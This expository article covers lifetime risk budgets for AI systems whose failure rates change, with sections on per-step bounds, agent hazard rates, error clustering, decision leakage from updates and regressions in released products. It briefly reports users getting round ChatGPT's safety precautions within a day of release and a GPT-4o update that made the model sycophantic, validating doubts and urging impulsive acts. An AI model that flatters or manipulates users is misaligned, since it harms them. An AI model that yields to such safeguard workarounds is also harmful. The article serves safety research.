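# Lifetime risk budgets for AI systems whose failure rate changes

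## Failure per step, lifetime risk and the constant-rate assumption

A lifetime risk budget is a limit on the probability that an AI system ever causes a specified serious failure while it is in service, such as a fatal drug recommendation or a command that takes down part of a power grid. Regulators of passenger aircraft have used probability limits since the 1960s. Such limits are harder to apply to AI because developers retrain and re-equip their systems after release, and because the people who use and attack those systems change what they do. The usual calculation ignores these changes and assumes that the failure rate stays constant throughout the system's life.

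A *step* is one consequential action or decision by the deployed system, such as sending a payment or running a command on a server. Exposure to risk is measured in steps, just as it is measured in miles for cars. The *failure rate*, written p, is the probability that the next step causes the specified failure, given that none has happened so far. The *lifetime risk* is the probability of at least one such failure over the whole deployment, across all versions of the system. The *risk budget* is the largest lifetime risk that those responsible have agreed to accept.

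Suppose a system will take 10 million consequential steps before its operator retires it, and its lifetime risk budget is 1%. With 10,000 users who each trigger one such step a day, it would reach that total in under three years. To stay within the budget, a constant failure rate can be at most about one in a billion per step.

### From one step to a lifetime

That figure comes from a short derivation. One step passes without the failure with probability 1 − p. Given that it did, the next step also passes with probability 1 − p, so both pass with probability (1 − p)^2, and n steps in a row pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The lifetime risk is whatever is left over:

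lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Multiplying out the power gives np − n(n − 1)p²/2 + …. When np is small, the terms after the first are negligible, so the lifetime risk is roughly np. In the example, np is 10,000,000 × 0.000000001, or 1%, while the full formula gives 0.995%. The approximation is cautious because np is never below the true value.

The shortcut np stops being useful when np is large. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out a case with a harm probability of 0.1 per action over 25 actions. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives about 0.93, while the shortcut gives 2.5, which is not a probability. The paper proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper bound on the harm probability of each action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. It tests several versions in a simulated gambling game in which an agent picks among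 ten options up to 25 times and a reward above a set limit ends the game in an explosion. One version was given the true harm probabilities. With a strict enough threshold it nearly eliminated explosions, but with a threshold of 0.1 they were common. This version made no mistakes about any single action, but the total risk that a per-step limit allows depends on the number of steps.

The same arithmetic can also convert a lifetime budget into a per-step allowance. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for estimating and monitoring AI risk over time, includes a rule that divides the total permitted failure probability equally among three components of risk and all future steps. With the running example's numbers, each component would get about one in three billion per step. The rule also subtracts a margin for error in the estimated probabilities. That margin has to fit within the allowance, so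 the estimates would have to be accurate to within one in three billion.

Aviation's best-known failure limit, one in a billion per flight hour, came from the same kind of division. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, recounts how British regulators derived it in the 1960s while certifying Concorde. They put the probability of a severe accident at about one in a million per flight hour and attributed a tenth of such accidents to the design of aircraft systems, which left one in 10 million per hour for systems. They assumed that systems could fail catastrophically in at most a hundred ways and split the allowance equally among them, which gave the one-in-a-billion limit for each.

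The FAA still uses that figure for an "extremely improbable" failure, which it defines in words as one not anticipated during the total operational life of all airplanes of a type. Converting the rate into the lifetime risk that this definition describes requires the fleet's total flight hours. If one failure condition sits exactly at the limit, a fleet that flies 10 million hours faces a 1% risk from it, and a fleet that flies ten times as long faces nearly 10%. The FAA does not accept meeting the limit as proof of compliance if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

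The probability of at least one failure never exceeds the sum of the failure probabilities of the individual steps, even if the steps are dependent. An AI system's steps are dependent, since a single hidden flaw can affect thousands of them. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent with software tools should go ahead with an action, relies on a closely related fact. It defines each step's failure probability given the history, the proposed action and the state of the environment, weights it by the severity of the consequence, and adds up the results in a ledger without assuming independence.

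Dependence between steps matters when the harm takes several steps to complete. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which studies tests in which an agent attempts the successive milestones of a dangerous task, gives an example where treating the steps as independent fails. Suppose a hidden trait, present with probability r, makes every attempt succeed, and without it every attempt fails. Each milestone then has success probability r, and so does a two-milestone task, whereas assuming independence would give r². If r is one in a thousand, that assumption understates the risk by a factor of a thousand. The paper therefore requires the cap on each step's probability to hold after every complete history, not just on average. Anyone drawing up a budget has to decide early whether the failure in question is one bad step or a combination of steps.

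### The guaranteed-safe AI framework and its per-step bound

One ambitious way to obtain the per-step figure is to prove it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world around it, including how uncertain that description is. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee. At best, this guarantee is a proof that the system never violates the specification; more modestly, it is an upper bound on the probability that it does. The argument for this approach is that testers can miss serious failures, and that test results carry over only if the test inputs resemble those in use.

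Dalrymple and colleagues give a small worked example as part of their reply to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately. In the example, the specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) per step. If the verifier proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model, the system should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n.

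This is the constant-rate formula with ε in place of p. However, ε is the chance that the world model is wrong, and a wrong model need not lead to a failure, so 1 − (1 − ε)^n is an upper bound on the lifetime risk rather than an estimate of it. With ε at one in a billion and 10 million steps, the guarantee is just over 99%, and the running example stays within its budget.

One error in a billion steps is a very demanding standard for a model that has to include people. The framework's proponents doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model should instead specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the proof should hold for all of them. This makes an error less likely but makes the proof harder.

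The bound also needs one ε that holds from the first step to the last. The probability that the model is right throughout is a product of n factors, and the bound replaces each factor with the same floor, 1 − ε. The true chance of error can vary from step to step as long as it never exceeds ε. If the world model has a 5% chance of being wrong on a single step, perhaps the first after an update, the argument cannot support a guarantee above 95%, however good the model is on the other 9,999,999 steps.

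A verifier could keep the bound valid by choosing an ε large enough for the worst stretch of the deployment, but this can greatly overstate the risk. If the worst stretch has an error probability of one in 100 million, using that value everywhere raises the ceiling on lifetime risk from 1% to about 9.5%, even if the stretch is short. Avoiding this overestimate requires a formula in which the rate can vary from step to step.

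### Whether the rate is constant when nobody changes anything

The evidence on whether an unaltered agent's failure rate stays constant comes from benchmarks. In these, a failure means that the agent did not complete its task, and exposure is measured in minutes of the time a human would need. The evidence therefore bears on catastrophic failures only by analogy.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, had found that agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate, or "hazard rate" in survival analysis, roughly explained the pattern. If the rate is constant, the agent's chance of failing in the next minute does not depend on how far it has come, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. The agent then has a half-life, which is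 the task length it can manage with 50% success. The length it can manage with 80% success should be 0.32 times as long. METR's estimate of this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, was 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which has an extra parameter for whether the hazard rises or falls. The estimate indicated a falling hazard for every model tested. Ord accepted the result and gave up his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

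By November that conclusion was in doubt too. Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that success curves of this kind cannot show whether the hazard declines within each task. If some tasks are harder than others and each has its own constant hazard, the pooled curve looks as if the hazard declines, because the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately the easy ones. A hazard that rises within each task can produce the same curve. Ord had raised the possibility of mixing tasks with different hazards in a footnote to his first paper.

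For a risk budget, I think whether the hazard rate rises or falls matters less than how little we can infer from the data about high reliability. Ord notes this uncertainty for ordinary work. The Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20. The running example requires 99% reliability over 10 million steps.

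Zhao also ran four experiments on two openly available models, using a task whose steps can be checked one by one. In every experiment, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that the short and long versions shared. Much of the effect seems to come from the longer lists in the long version's prompt. A failure rate measured in short tests can therefore be too low for long runs, even when the model has not been updated.

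### What breaks the assumption

Forecasts of rare failures tend to hold everything fixed except scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from evaluation queries to the far larger number that a model meets in deployment, possibly billions, and explicitly leaves out distribution shift, a change in the mix of inputs and situations. Its authors hope that for many risks past queries will be representative of future ones. Over a deployment of several years, four kinds of change work against that hope:

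- The developer changes the model. Retraining replaces the system's *policy*, the rule by which it picks its next action, and any proof or test result concerned the old policy.
- The developer changes the scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and the ability to act over many steps. A model that could only draft a bank transfer last week may be able to send one today, with no change to the model itself.
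- The users change. Dalrymple and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. If human drivers grow used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the inference from those miles may no longer hold.
- Attackers learn. OpenAI evaluated the model behind ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Here the failure rate can climb while the system stays exactly as it was.

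In the guaranteed-safe framework, a guarantee applies to one policy paired with one world model. Retraining and new scaffolding change the policy, and new tools also give the world model more actions to cover. New users and better attackers make the world model wrong without changing the policy. Dalrymple and colleagues write that one should assume the distribution will shift, since powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. One of their remedies is to approve a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or falls back to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Each guarantee then covers a shorter period, but the system's life is no shorter. Ten successive approvals of a million steps each, with a 1% risk allowed each time, permit a lifetime risk of nearly 10%.

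Suppose the operator in the running example replaces the model after 4 million steps without a failure. The original plan allotted about 0.4 percentage points of risk to those steps and 0.6 to the remaining 6 million. The budget left for the new version depends on whether the old steps were as safe as planned, and on whether a clean record entitles the operator to reclaim the risk allotted to them. The operator must also determine which safety claims to establish again. The safety specification may still apply, and so may a proof about an unchanged component. But the one-in-a-billion failure rate was a claim about the old model, so the operator needs new justification for applying it to the new one.

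## Lifetime risk when the failure rate changes

An operator who replaces the model after 4 million steps needs a formula that accepts one failure rate before the update and another after it. Write p_t for the failure rate at step t. The derivation is the same as for a constant rate, except that each step now has its own factor:

lifetime risk = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n)

If all the p_t are equal, this reduces to the constant-rate formula. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how errors spread through AI agents' runs, uses the same product for any failure from which a run cannot recover.

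For budgeting, a sum is handier than a product. The first failure can fall on step t only if the system reaches step t and then fails there. The second event has probability p_t, so the chance that the first failure falls on step t is at most p_t. Adding over all the steps gives a bound:

lifetime risk ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n

When the rates add up to 1%, the bound overstates the risk by at most 0.005 percentage points. An operator can therefore track the remaining budget by subtracting p_t at each step t.

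Suppose one version in the running example has a failure rate of one in 10 million, a hundred times the constant rate that the budget allows. Over 100,000 steps, it adds 100,000 × 0.0000001, or 1%, to the lifetime risk. That uses the whole budget in 1% of the system's life, or ten days at 10,000 steps a day, so the other 9.9 million steps would have to carry no risk. If they run at one in a billion instead, they add 0.99%, and the lifetime risk comes to about 2% whether the ten days at the higher rate come first or last.

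### Why each rate is conditional on survival

The failure rate is defined as conditional on no earlier failure, and the product is wrong without that condition. In the two-milestone task, ignoring a hidden trait understated the risk, but the same mistake can overstate it. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a system has a flaw that makes every step fail, and that otherwise no step fails. Without the condition, every step has a failure probability of one in a thousand, and raising 0.999 to the 10,000th power gives the system almost no chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The true chance is 99.9%. The conditional rates give the right answer because p_1 is one in a thousand and every later rate is zero, since a system that has survived its first step does not have the flaw.

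Wang and colleagues distinguish two conditional failure rates. One is the rate for a particular history, which includes the task, the agent's actions so far and the active safeguards. The other is the average rate over all histories that reach step t without a failure, and this average is the one to use in the product. Histories drop out of the average once the system fails, so the average can decrease from step to step even if the rate in each history stays constant.

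### Deployments without a planned end

At any constant failure rate above zero, the probability of survival shrinks towards zero as steps accumulate, so an endless deployment is certain to fail. If the rate falls, failure may not be certain. As long as every p_t is below 1, the system has a positive chance of never failing if and only if the infinite sum p_1 + p_2 + … is finite.

To prove this, suppose first that the sum is infinite. Since 1 − p is at most e^(−p), the probability of surviving n steps is at most e^(−(p_1 + … + p_n)), which goes to zero as n grows. Now suppose that the sum is finite. Then beyond some step the remaining rates add up to less than one half, so a system that gets that far has a better than even chance of never failing. Only finitely many steps come before that point, and each leaves some chance of survival, so the system has a positive probability of getting that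 far and then never failing.

Suppose the operator replaces the system every million steps, forever. The first version fails at a rate of five per billion steps, and each new version halves the rate. The first version adds 0.5% to lifetime risk, the second adds 0.25%, and the third adds 0.125%. The total over all versions is 1%.

Steady improvement is not enough if it is too slow. If the second version has half the first one's rate, the third a third, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the rate still falls toward zero, but the versions' risks add up without limit. The fourth version takes the total past 1% and the thirty-first takes it past 2%. Failure is still certain eventually, though it may take a very long time.

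Growing use can cancel an improvement. If the rate halves with each version, as before, but each version runs for twice as many steps as the last, every version adds 0.5% to the lifetime risk. The first runs for a million steps at five failures in a billion, the second for 2 million at 2.5 in a billion, and so on. Two versions use up the 1% budget. In general, if use is multiplied by g and the rate by r with each version, the sum of the versions' risks stays finite only if g × r is below 1, and it equals the first version's risk divided by 1 − gr. If use doubles each time and the first version's risk is 0.5%, the rate has to fall to a quarter of its previous value with each version to keep the total at 1%.

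The total number of failures by AI agents can rise even as their benchmark results improve. METR found that the length of the tasks that agents complete with 50% success was doubling about every seven months, and Ord pointed out that a failure rate halving every seven months would explain it. If users respond to each halving by handing over tasks that are twice as long, each task is as likely to fail as before. If they also hand over more tasks, the total number of failures rises.

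The finite-sum condition concerns failure rates that nobody can observe in advance. In the halving example, the eleventh version has a failure rate of about five in a trillion, and someone needs a reason to believe that figure.

### An uncertain rate, and the cost of drawing again

So far the failure rate has changed in a known way, but more often the operator does not know the rate of the version now running. Suppose a new version has a 0.9 probability of being good, with a failure rate of one in 10 billion, and a 0.1 probability of being bad, with a rate of one in 10 million. The good version's rate is ten times lower than the running example requires.

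If the operator keeps one version for all 10 million steps, a good version has a lifetime risk of 0.1% and a bad one has a risk of about 63%. The average, weighted by the probability of each, is about 6.4%. If the operator instead updates every million steps, and each of the ten versions is independently good or bad, then each version has a 0.96% chance of failing and the chance that at least one fails is about 9.2%.

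The average version is equally good in both plans, but keeping the same version makes use of its record. After a million steps without a failure, the probability that a version is bad drops from 10% to 9.1%, because a bad version would have had a 9.5% chance of failing by then. After 9 million steps without a failure, the probability is down to 4.3%, and the risk of failure in the final million steps is 0.42%. If the operator brings in a new version at that point, the probability of a bad one returns to 10%, and the risk in the final million steps is 0.96%.

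The failure rate of the version that stays in place therefore falls from about ten in a billion to about four in a billion, although nothing in the system has changed. Zhao identified the same mixing effect in the success curves of AI agents, where tasks with different constant rates together look like one declining rate. The decline is real for a risk budget because it describes the failure rate the operator can justifiably expect. An operator who replaces the version loses this reduction.

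Independent versions are an extreme case, since most updates keep something of the old system. If each new version has a 50% chance of keeping its predecessor's failure rate and otherwise has a newly drawn one, the lifetime risk is about 8.6%. How much of the old version's operating record an operator may count toward the new version depends on what the two share.

Both plans far exceed the 1% budget, and almost all of the excess comes from bad versions. To meet the budget with a single version, the developer would have to reduce the chance of a bad one from 10% to about 1.4%. With ten independent versions, the chance would have to be below 1% for each. Suppose that one candidate in ten is bad, and that a release test passes every good candidate and one in ten of the bad ones. About 1.1% of the released versions are then bad, which is low enough for a single version but not for ten.

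### Updates that repair known faults

The example is biased against updates in one respect, because it assumes the developer learns nothing. Real developers update partly because they have found a fault, and in that case the new version is not a random draw from the same distribution.

Suppose the first version is the same as before, bad with probability 0.1, but the developer now looks for the flaw after every million steps. If the flaw is there, the developer finds and removes it half the time. The developer leaves a good version unchanged. The lifetime risk over ten versions is then about 1.8%, compared with 6.4% for the operator who never updates. Most of the remaining risk comes from the first million steps, before any repair.

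This result assumes that the repair doesn't break anything else. If each update also introduces a new flaw of the same size into about 3.6% of good versions, the advantage over leaving the system alone disappears. An argument for frequent updates needs to estimate both how often an update removes a serious fault and how often it adds one. The second rate is harder to estimate because developers know which fault they set out to fix but not which one they introduced.

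Some evidence suggests that agents' records contain information developers could use to make repairs. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something that contradicted the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A developer who reads such records could find faults that the agents left uncorrected. But these runs were already known to have failed. If a system has never had a serious failure, its operator has to look for warnings in millions of apparently normal steps.

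The case for leaving a version unchanged is strongest when it has a long clean record and no known serious fault. A known serious fault weakens that case because it gives the operator a specific reason to think the failure rate is too high, and a clean record does not rule that out.

### What the half-life debate adds

These calculations need values for p_t, and the largest body of data on how an AI system's failure rate changes is the benchmark results behind the half-life debate. Ord's constant-rate model treats a long task as a series of many subtasks, all of which have to succeed. It predicts that an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks should succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds. Each additional nine of reliability shortens the task length by a factor of about ten.

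People did not fit a constant failure rate. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant rate would then predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but the observed figure was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the curve mixes people of different ability.

The Weibull curve's extra parameter is 1 when the failure rate is constant and lower when the rate falls. In the later fit that changed Ord's mind, it was around 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people. For a fixed 50% length, a falling rate moves more of the risk to the start of the task. With a value of 0.6, the agent in the example above would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds or less.

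Other work has found that the constant-rate curve fits well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tests it on mathematical programming problems, measuring length by human solving time, and reports that real models come close to it. The paper treats the curve as a null model because many of these problems depend on one correct insight rather than a long chain of steps. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, counted steps directly in synthetic tasks of up to 32 steps. The constant-rate curve fitted best of three candidates in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

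A good fit of this kind is weak evidence that the rate is constant. In the same experiments, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. In one of Mittal's tasks, the agent follows a hidden chain, looking up each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, succeeded 87% of the time with eight links. With sixteen links, a constant failure rate per link would give 76%, but the model succeeded 13% of the time. Most of the models in the study were small or old by late 2026, so the way success falls as tasks get longer matters more than the exact percentages.

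Measuring task length in human time also causes problems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve. The relation was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so tasks that took people ten times as long were barely harder for the models. A constant failure rate per human minute cannot hold in that range, however the failure rate behaves from step to step. METR (2026) has also warned that its time horizons are imprecise and do not measure how long an AI can work on its own. An operator who counts exposure in steps cannot convert a half-life in human minutes into a p_t without strong assumptions about the tasks.

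Zhao extracted more information from METR's data by using its repeated runs of each agent on the same task. If every task has its own constant failure rate, completing a task in two separate runs is exactly as hard as completing a task of the same kind that is twice as long. If the rate rises during a task, the double-length task is harder than the two runs, and if the rate falls, the double-length task is easier. The comparison works even when some tasks are harder than others, because both runs are of the same task.

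Zhao applied the method to two releases of METR's data. The main analyses gave no evidence of a falling failure rate for any model, and they often suggested a rising rate for the most capable models. When Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, to avoid errors shared within a batch, the results suggested a rising rate for all five of the most capable models in the older release and for three of the five with enough data in the newer one. When the newer analysis used only tasks that METR had timed with human workers, the results did not suggest a rising rate for any of ten models.

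All of this also assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same kind. Zhao's own experiments contradict this assumption, because models did worse on the same early steps when the task was longer. In one experiment, the share of runs that got the first 24 steps right fell from 87% to 72%. Models may therefore fail more often on a long task because it is harder from early on, and data on final success alone usually cannot distinguish this from a failure rate that rises during the task.

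### Whether errors become likelier as a run goes on

The experiments that check individual steps avoid this problem. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers and had them keep a running total as new words came in. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but when they answered without written-out reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the record of earlier answers. Models made more mistakes later on when the record contained more wrong answers, and even with an entirely correct record they did somewhat worse at turn 100 than at the start. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected by past mistakes.

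In ordinary agent runs, an error is much more likely after another error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs and used labels for each step in the software and computer-use runs. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Difficult tasks explain part of this because they produce both the first error and the second. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same model on the same task and still finds that one departure from the usual sequence of tool calls makes another 22.7 percentage points more likely.

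The effect is smaller when researchers insert the errors themselves. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) adds invalid actions and their error messages to an agent's history, which lowers task success by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral additions of the same length do. Task success is a different measure from the correctness of the next step, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the smaller effect is a reason to be cautious about treating the raw association as causal.

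Clustering of errors affects a lifetime budget in two opposite ways. If any wrong step counts as the failure, clustering reduces the share of runs that fail at a given average error rate, because only the first error in a run matters. The 40.4% error rate after a wrong step is then irrelevant. If an agent's steps follow the software-engineering figures exactly, about 4.8% of them are wrong in the long run. Independent errors at that rate would leave 25% of 28-step runs free of error. With clustering, a step that doesn't follow an error has a 3% chance of being wrong, so 0.97^28, or 43%, of runs are free of error.

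The serious failures that budgets cover are more likely to grow out of smaller errors, and in that case clustering raises the risk. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model of three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 3%, and a contaminated run fails irreversibly with probability 5%. If the agent never recovers, about 10% of runs last 100 steps without irreversible failure. If a contaminated run recovers with probability 25% per step, about 60% do. The failure rate in this model changes although the system does not. It is zero on the first step, since a clean run must become contaminated before it can fail, and then climbs until it levels off at about 3% per step without recovery and about 0.5% with it.

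How well agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on their environment. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents solved the task in 72% of the runs in which they made a mistake. These agents mostly failed to notice the mistake themselves, but they recovered because failing tests exposed it. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Recovering from only some errors seems to help little. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that in 727 runs with errors, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none.

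None of these studies isolates the failure rate before any failure has happened, which is the rate the product formula needs. Zhao's step-by-step experiments, in which both models reason before answering, come closest because they record the first wrong step in each run. If the second half of a run had been as risky as the first, the probability of completing the run without a mistake would have been 13 to 63 percentage points higher, depending on the experiment. Earlier mistakes cannot explain the added risk, because it is measured only in runs that had none up to that point. The risk need not rise in every instance, and chains of arithmetic differ greatly from the actions of a deployed agent, but this is the most direct evidence so far against a constant failure rate within a run.

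If serious failures behave the same way, an operator has to budget risk by position in the run as well as by version. Suppose the rate is one in a billion in the first half of every run and three in a billion in the second half. The average is two in a billion, which gives the running example a lifetime risk of 2%. Tests that stopped halfway through each run would have indicated 1%. Shorter runs would help. When Zhao gave a model the second half of a long calculation as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the model's failure rate fell back to that of a short task. An operator can do this only where something outside the model can check the intermediate value.

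## How retraining, new tools and growing capability change the failure rate

An operator who budgets by version needs to know how an update changes the failure rate. An update changes the behaviour the developer meant to change, affects other behaviour too, and can change what the system can do. Developers test the intended change most directly, but a lifetime budget has to cover all three effects.

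Suppose a tenth of the steps in the running example concern medical questions, and every kind of step has a failure rate of one in a billion. The operator retrains the model on medical questions and eliminates failures on those steps, which lowers the overall rate by a tenth. If the rate on all the other steps rises by about 11%, the overall rate returns to one in a billion.

### Decisions that change outside the intended region

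Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured how often updates to language models change decisions that the developer meant to leave alone. Before training, the developer commits to a *declared change envelope*, which is the set of inputs, such as medical questions, on which the update should change decisions. Committing first prevents the developer from drawing the envelope around whatever changed. After training, the old and new models receive the same inputs, and the *leakage* rate is the share of inputs outside the envelope on which their decisions differ. A changed decision counts as leakage even if it is better, so measuring the rate doesn't require knowing the right answers.

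The researchers trained 256 variants of six models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their test traffic was a pool of 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, including medicine, law and news. The training methods included full retraining of every weight, reinforcement learning, direct editing of stored facts, and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One update trained a model on 2,000 medical questions, another on 2,000 legal questions, and another taught a model an office rule to file science and technology news under business.

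With LoRA, only about 7% to 36% of the decisions that these three updates changed were inside the envelope. The medical update to Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two main models, changed 22.1% of medical decisions and 9.9% of the others. Since more than four-fifths of the traffic was not medical, two-thirds of the changed decisions were outside medicine. Some of these changes are numerical noise, because processing the same questions in different batches slightly alters the rounding in a model's arithmetic, but rebatching the old model changed only 0.7% of its decisions.

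Average accuracy concealed most of these changes because newly correct decisions largely offset new errors. After the medical update, Qwen's accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of its decisions there switched between right and wrong. About 4.4% went from wrong to right and 3.3% from right to wrong.

The filing rule shows how such a side effect can arise. In its training data, science and technology was always option D and business was always C, so both main models largely learned a rule about option letters rather than news topics. Outside the envelope, more than 80% of the changed decisions moved to C, and accuracy fell by 7 to 11 points. Shuffling the order of the options in training cut Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%, still about eleven times the noise level.

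Across all 256 variants, leakage closely followed one quantity, the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the old and new models on inputs outside the envelope. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the old model gives answer y the probability p(y) and the new model gives it q(y), then

KL = sum over all answers y of p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))

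This measure is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when the new model gives low probability to answers that were likely under the old one. Its rank correlation with leakage was 0.94, where 1 would mean that the variants rank in the same order on both.

Usama and Qadir also proved why the two are connected. Let g be the gap between the probabilities the old model gives its two most likely answers for an input. The decision can change only if the KL divergence on that input is at least g²/2. If those probabilities are 90% and 10%, g is 0.8 and the divergence must be at least 0.32. If they are 52% and 48%, a divergence of 0.0008 may be enough.

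A mild update therefore mostly changes decisions that were already close. The medical and legal updates changed 50–60% of outside decisions that were near-ties, but only 0.1–0.4% of those where the old model was most confident. This is somewhat reassuring, since a well-trained system should reject a catastrophic action by a wide margin. But 0.1% is a million times the failure rate allowed in the running example, so the operator still needs evidence that hardly any of those changes are dangerous.

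The developer can't easily predict which decisions an update will change. A description of the update's purpose and similarity to the training data were each about as good as chance at predicting which decisions would change outside the region of intended change. A short trial run of the update usually predicted them well. Even so, to keep leakage to 5%, the developer would have had to declare between 19% and 40% of all traffic as part of that region.

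### Anchoring and what it leaves uncertified

Making the update smaller is an obvious remedy, but it also weakens the intended change. When the researchers scaled LoRA updates down to a quarter, leakage fell to between 4.4% and 7.5%, but the share of science and technology articles that the models newly filed under business dropped from 83 percentage points to between 36 and 45. *Anchoring* worked better. It adds a penalty to training for diverging from the old model on a sample of ordinary questions:

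training loss = task loss + β × average KL divergence on the sample

β sets the weight of the penalty. With β at 1, leakage on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 21.8% to 1.6% for the filing rule, and the model still applied the rule. Part of that drop came from removing the confusion about letters, but even compared with the shuffled version, anchoring cut leakage from 7.9% to 1.8%. For the medical update, leakage fell from 9.9% to 3.3%. However, anchoring reduced Qwen's accuracy gain on the full set of medical questions from 2.8 points with ordinary LoRA to between 1.5 and 2.2.

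Anchoring works only if the sample has the same format as the traffic the developer wants to protect and training takes small enough steps to reduce the divergence on the sample. The sample's topics matter less than its format. On Mistral-7B, the researchers could not reliably certify a leakage rate below 5% for any of the variants.

For the two main models, no ordinary LoRA update could qualify for a certificate limiting the share of changed decisions to 5%. The anchored medical, legal and filing updates all qualified after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled questions, and did so again on held-out questions. A risk budget, however, needs certificates that limit the failure rate.

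The difference is large in the running example. Suppose the operator certifies 5% leakage for the update made after 4 million steps, and all 6 million remaining steps lie outside the envelope. The updated model may then decide differently from the old one on up to 300,000 of them. Keeping the total risk within the remaining 0.6% of the budget would require each changed decision to have at most a one-in-50-million chance of being the serious failure, even if the unchanged decisions carried no risk. Certifying 1% leakage would still allow 60,000 changed decisions, and numerical noise makes it hard to certify much less than 1%.

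An average can also hide a small class of inputs on which almost every decision has changed. One anchored update to specific facts leaked only 5.3% overall on Qwen but changed about 90% of answers about neighbouring entities, whose facts should have stayed the same. A rare serious failure could easily be confined to such a class. Usama and Qadir recommend declaring the classes that matter and certifying each one separately, but this helps only with classes the developer has thought of.

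The method does not work on open-ended chat. The researchers used another AI model to judge whether two responses had the same substance. Rebatching an unchanged model altered the substance of 21.4% of responses from Qwen and 11.4% from Llama-3.1-8B, the other main model, because tiny numerical differences grow over a long response. Ordinary updates altered 40% to 51% of responses. Anchored updates altered far fewer, but no version qualified for even a 10% certificate. The output of an agent that writes its own commands and messages is more like open-ended chat than answers to a multiple-choice test, so before using the method, its operator would have to reduce that output to decisions that can be compared, such as whether the agent sends a payment and to whom.

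### Regressions in released products

Companies have reported the same problem outside the laboratory. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. The update had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

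The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. Evidence that each change is safe by itself is therefore only weak evidence that the combination is safe.

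Changes to the software around the model can also cause failures. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that lowered the quality of work by Claude Code, its programming agent. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default level of reasoning, a bug that kept deleting the agent's record of its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it got past human and automated code review and several layers of tests. Weeks of internal testing found no problem with the instruction to write less, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them.

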